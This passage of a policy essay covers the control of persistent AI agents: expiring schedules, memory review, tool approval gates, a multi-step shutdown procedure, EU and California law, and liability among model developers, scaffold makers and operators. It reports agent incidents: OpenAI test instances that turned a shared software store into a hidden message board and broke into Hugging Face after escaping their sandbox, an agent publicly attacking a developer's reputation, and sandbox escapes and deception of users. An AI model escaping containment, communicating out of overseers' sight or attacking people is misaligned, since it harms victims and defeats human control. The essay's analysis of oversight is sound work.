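A loop needs an end date as well as a budget. The two OpenClaw agents that answered each other for nine days used only about 60,000 tokens, so a spending limit might never have stopped them. An agent that repairs things also needs a limit on attempts. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects companies to let agents handle computer outages without asking. He makes the plausible prediction that an agent will one day keep making a complicated failure worse while people fight to stop it. Requiring the agent to call a person after three failed repairs would bring people in earlier. However, the agent would also give up on jobs where the fourth attempt would have worked, and a loop that stops halfway can leave a mess.

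Schedules should expire unless the owner renews them. A bad checklist that leads to harm in 1% of half-hourly runs causes about 175 harmful acts a year. If the job expires after 30 days, the owner has to look at it again after about 14 harmful acts, or after three or four if it expires weekly. But weekly renewal interrupts the owner 52 times a year, and forgetting to renew could mean a missed bill. Renewal also helps only if the owner reads the checklist, and many won't if renewing takes one click.

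Owners can review what the agent is about to store permanently and delete memories that are out of date. Both take time, and deleting a note doesn't remove conclusions that the agent has drawn from it. In the *ConsistencyGate* experiments, checking facts before storage cut contamination by about 30% but also kept out some true facts. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest suspending memory updates when a series of interactions starts to look unsafe. The agent could then keep working from its old notes, but it might pay a bill twice because it couldn't record the first payment, so payments need a separate log.

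The evidence is strongest for limits on tools. In the GHOST experiments, checking actions against stored rules prevented nearly all of one small model's failures, while a reminder in the prompt barely helped. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise want the model only to propose actions and separate software to decide which to allow. Low-risk actions would go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need an independent check. For example, the assistant could file an email by itself but would have to ask before writing to a new supplier. Before it paid a firm whose bank account had changed, someone would have to phone that firm on a known number.

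Approval requests take time and attention, and people stop reading them. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human oversight is only nominal if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to object. Fewer requests would help. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, so an owner who had to confirm only those would get one request for every 125 calls. This works only if the software recognises which calls are irreversible.

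Instances that don't need to cooperate should have separate storage and separate accounts. In July, OpenAI gave each instance its own sandbox but let all of them use the same software store, which the instances turned into a message board. Making the store read-only for instances would have closed that channel, although they might have found another. Separation also keeps instances from catching each other's mistakes.

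### Switching everything off

Stopping the current run leaves an agent's alarms, passwords and background scripts in place. A complete shutdown takes several steps:

1. Pause the scheduler and block new events, so that nothing starts another run.
2. Stop all running instances and any scripts they have left behind.
3. Revoke passwords and access tokens at the services that issued them. Deleting the agent's copy doesn't disable other copies.
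4. Save the memory, logs and schedule somewhere the agent can't reach.
5. Delete pending jobs, unfinished events and shared notes from the live system.
6. Tell outsiders about unfinished payments and promises, and watch for signs of a restart.

The order can change in an emergency. An owner who sees an agent deleting email should cut off its mailbox access first, but should always save the records before deleting them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, warns that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company notices the incident.

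A full shutdown also interrupts useful work, and anything else that used the same passwords will stop working until someone issues new ones. OpenAI's clean-up in July is good evidence that the extra steps are necessary, though it doesn't prove that a list like this one is sufficient. Staff had to remove accounts and message channels as well as stop the runs, and a different model had already used what earlier instances left behind.

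When lawmakers discuss shutdown, they usually mean shutting down the model. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study "kill switches" (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A switch that only cut off the model would stop every agent that used it from reasoning, including the harmless ones, but the agents' scripts and passwords would keep working.

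### Rules for models and rules for systems

European law treats a model and the system around it separately. The Code of Practice offers companies one way to meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. It does not apply to AI systems. The chairs expected the chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

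Scaffolds still matter under the Code, because signatories have to consider the software into which others may foreseeably build their model. They also commit to testing the model with scaffolding and tools like those they expect it to have, including known setups for similar models. A company whose models already run in OpenClaw would find it hard to justify leaving OpenClaw out of its tests. The wording doesn't settle whether the test agent should have three months of notes or an empty memory. A signatory that sells its own agent has to monitor the model inside that agent after release.

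The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, were due to start a year later. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that even a less advanced model may pose systemic risk because of its scaffolding. The duties would still fall on the model's provider, so a scaffold maker with no model of its own, such as the maker of OpenClaw, has no duties under this chapter of the Act.

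California's SB 53 also concentrates on developers. It requires developers of the largest foundation models to produce safety frameworks and report incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that they must also assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send the results to the state every three months. This duty is relevant to persistent agents because OpenAI's instances did their damage while the research model was still unreleased.

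The law sets a high threshold for catastrophe. The definition quoted in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* covers only foreseeable risks that one incident will kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The reporting rules are broader, and according to the law firm ZwillGen, they give developers 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, to report model behaviour that causes or seriously risks death, injury or loss of control. A deadline doesn't help much until a company knows that its own agents are responsible, and OpenAI took at least a week to find that out.

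*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. New York and Illinois have followed the same approach. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers traded away liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against the bill.

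Moses points out that California still sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A newer law, SB 813, creates a voluntary audit system. If someone later sues the developer, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Recommendations on compulsory outside checks were due on 16 November 2026. The federal government may also resist any binding rule, as a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

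None of these rules requires the owner of a mailbox assistant to set an end date or revoke a password. Owners are mostly liable under general law, for example if their carelessness injures someone or they break a contract.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change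 its practices and give up profits from them.

The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards for its experiments and missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. Staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, which fits the second claim. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 19 July led staff to the runs. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, so on either account it noticed before OpenAI did.

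The complaint also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is hard to tell how unusual that is without knowing how serious these cases were or how many tests the company ran. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding the details.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The other incidents that summer support the first claim. But a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. In May, two months before the attack, METR had published a list of cases of agents escaping sandboxes and deceiving users.

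Hochstein drew nearly the opposite lesson from the attack, that agents can behave in ways no human would have expected. Both views can be right. Although OpenAI's staff could hardly have predicted a message board with a manager and volunteers, they could have predicted that models with their safeguards off, told to break into software, might break into the wrong software if the sandbox failed to contain them.

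The court can decide who was responsible without separating the model's autonomy from the scaffold's, because OpenAI trained the model, built the test and ran it. OpenAI therefore held every duty that someone might have neglected.

### When nobody holds all three roles

With MJ Rathbun, these roles belonged to different people. An anonymous person ran the agent, volunteers had written its scaffold, OpenClaw, and a separate company provided the model. Shambaugh suffered a public attack on his reputation, a harm far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophe. To sue, he would first have to find out who the operator was. OpenClaw's developers didn't choose the agent's goal and couldn't switch the agent off. The model's provider may not have known that the agent existed.

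The case for placing duties on model developers is that only they can change what training has put into the weights. They are also few enough to regulate and can afford long tests. But training can't stop an owner from giving an agent a bad goal and the password to a bank account. Developers who had to answer for everything their customers did would probably restrict access or watch customers much more closely.

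Scaffold makers can often prevent harm most cheaply, because many owners never change the default settings. In American negligence law, a well-known test from the judge Learned Hand asks whether a precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that automatic expiry of scheduled jobs lowers each owner's yearly chance of losing €2,000 by one in a thousand. The feature is then worth €2 a year to each owner. An owner who needs an hour to set it up, at €20 an hour, has little reason to do so. If the maker can build it once for €50,000 and has 100,000 users, it costs 50 cents per user. On these invented figures, the maker would be careless to leave it out, but an owner would not be.

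This argument works better for companies than for volunteers. A company that runs agents on its own servers can enforce an end date and shut an agent down. But anyone can delete that end date from a copy of an open-source program, or write a simple scaffold in an evening. A strict duty on volunteers might just lead them to stop publishing their work.

Operators choose the goal, grant the permissions and benefit from the work. They can usually also stop the agent, and TechTarget advises companies to know, before connecting an agent, how quickly they could stop it. Making operators answer for the results gives them a reason to set limits. This is harsher on a private owner who relied on the default settings and can't inspect the model or much of the code. It also has no effect if no one can find the operator.

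A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party controls. Developers would answer for the model's tendencies and their own tests, companies that sell scaffolds would answer for the defaults and a working shutdown, and operators would answer for goals and permissions. More than one party can be at fault for the same harm. If Rathbun's operator told it not to ask before publishing, a platform that made this easy could share the blame, but the operator would still be responsible.

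Victims would still need a way to reach whoever can stop an agent. The Code's examples of safety measures include identification for models and tools for monitoring incidents among agents. If Rathbun's posts had carried an identifier that its model provider could match to an account, Shambaugh could have asked the provider to pass on a complaint or suspend the account, without learning the operator's name. But an operator who ran a downloaded model on a home computer could leave the identifier out.
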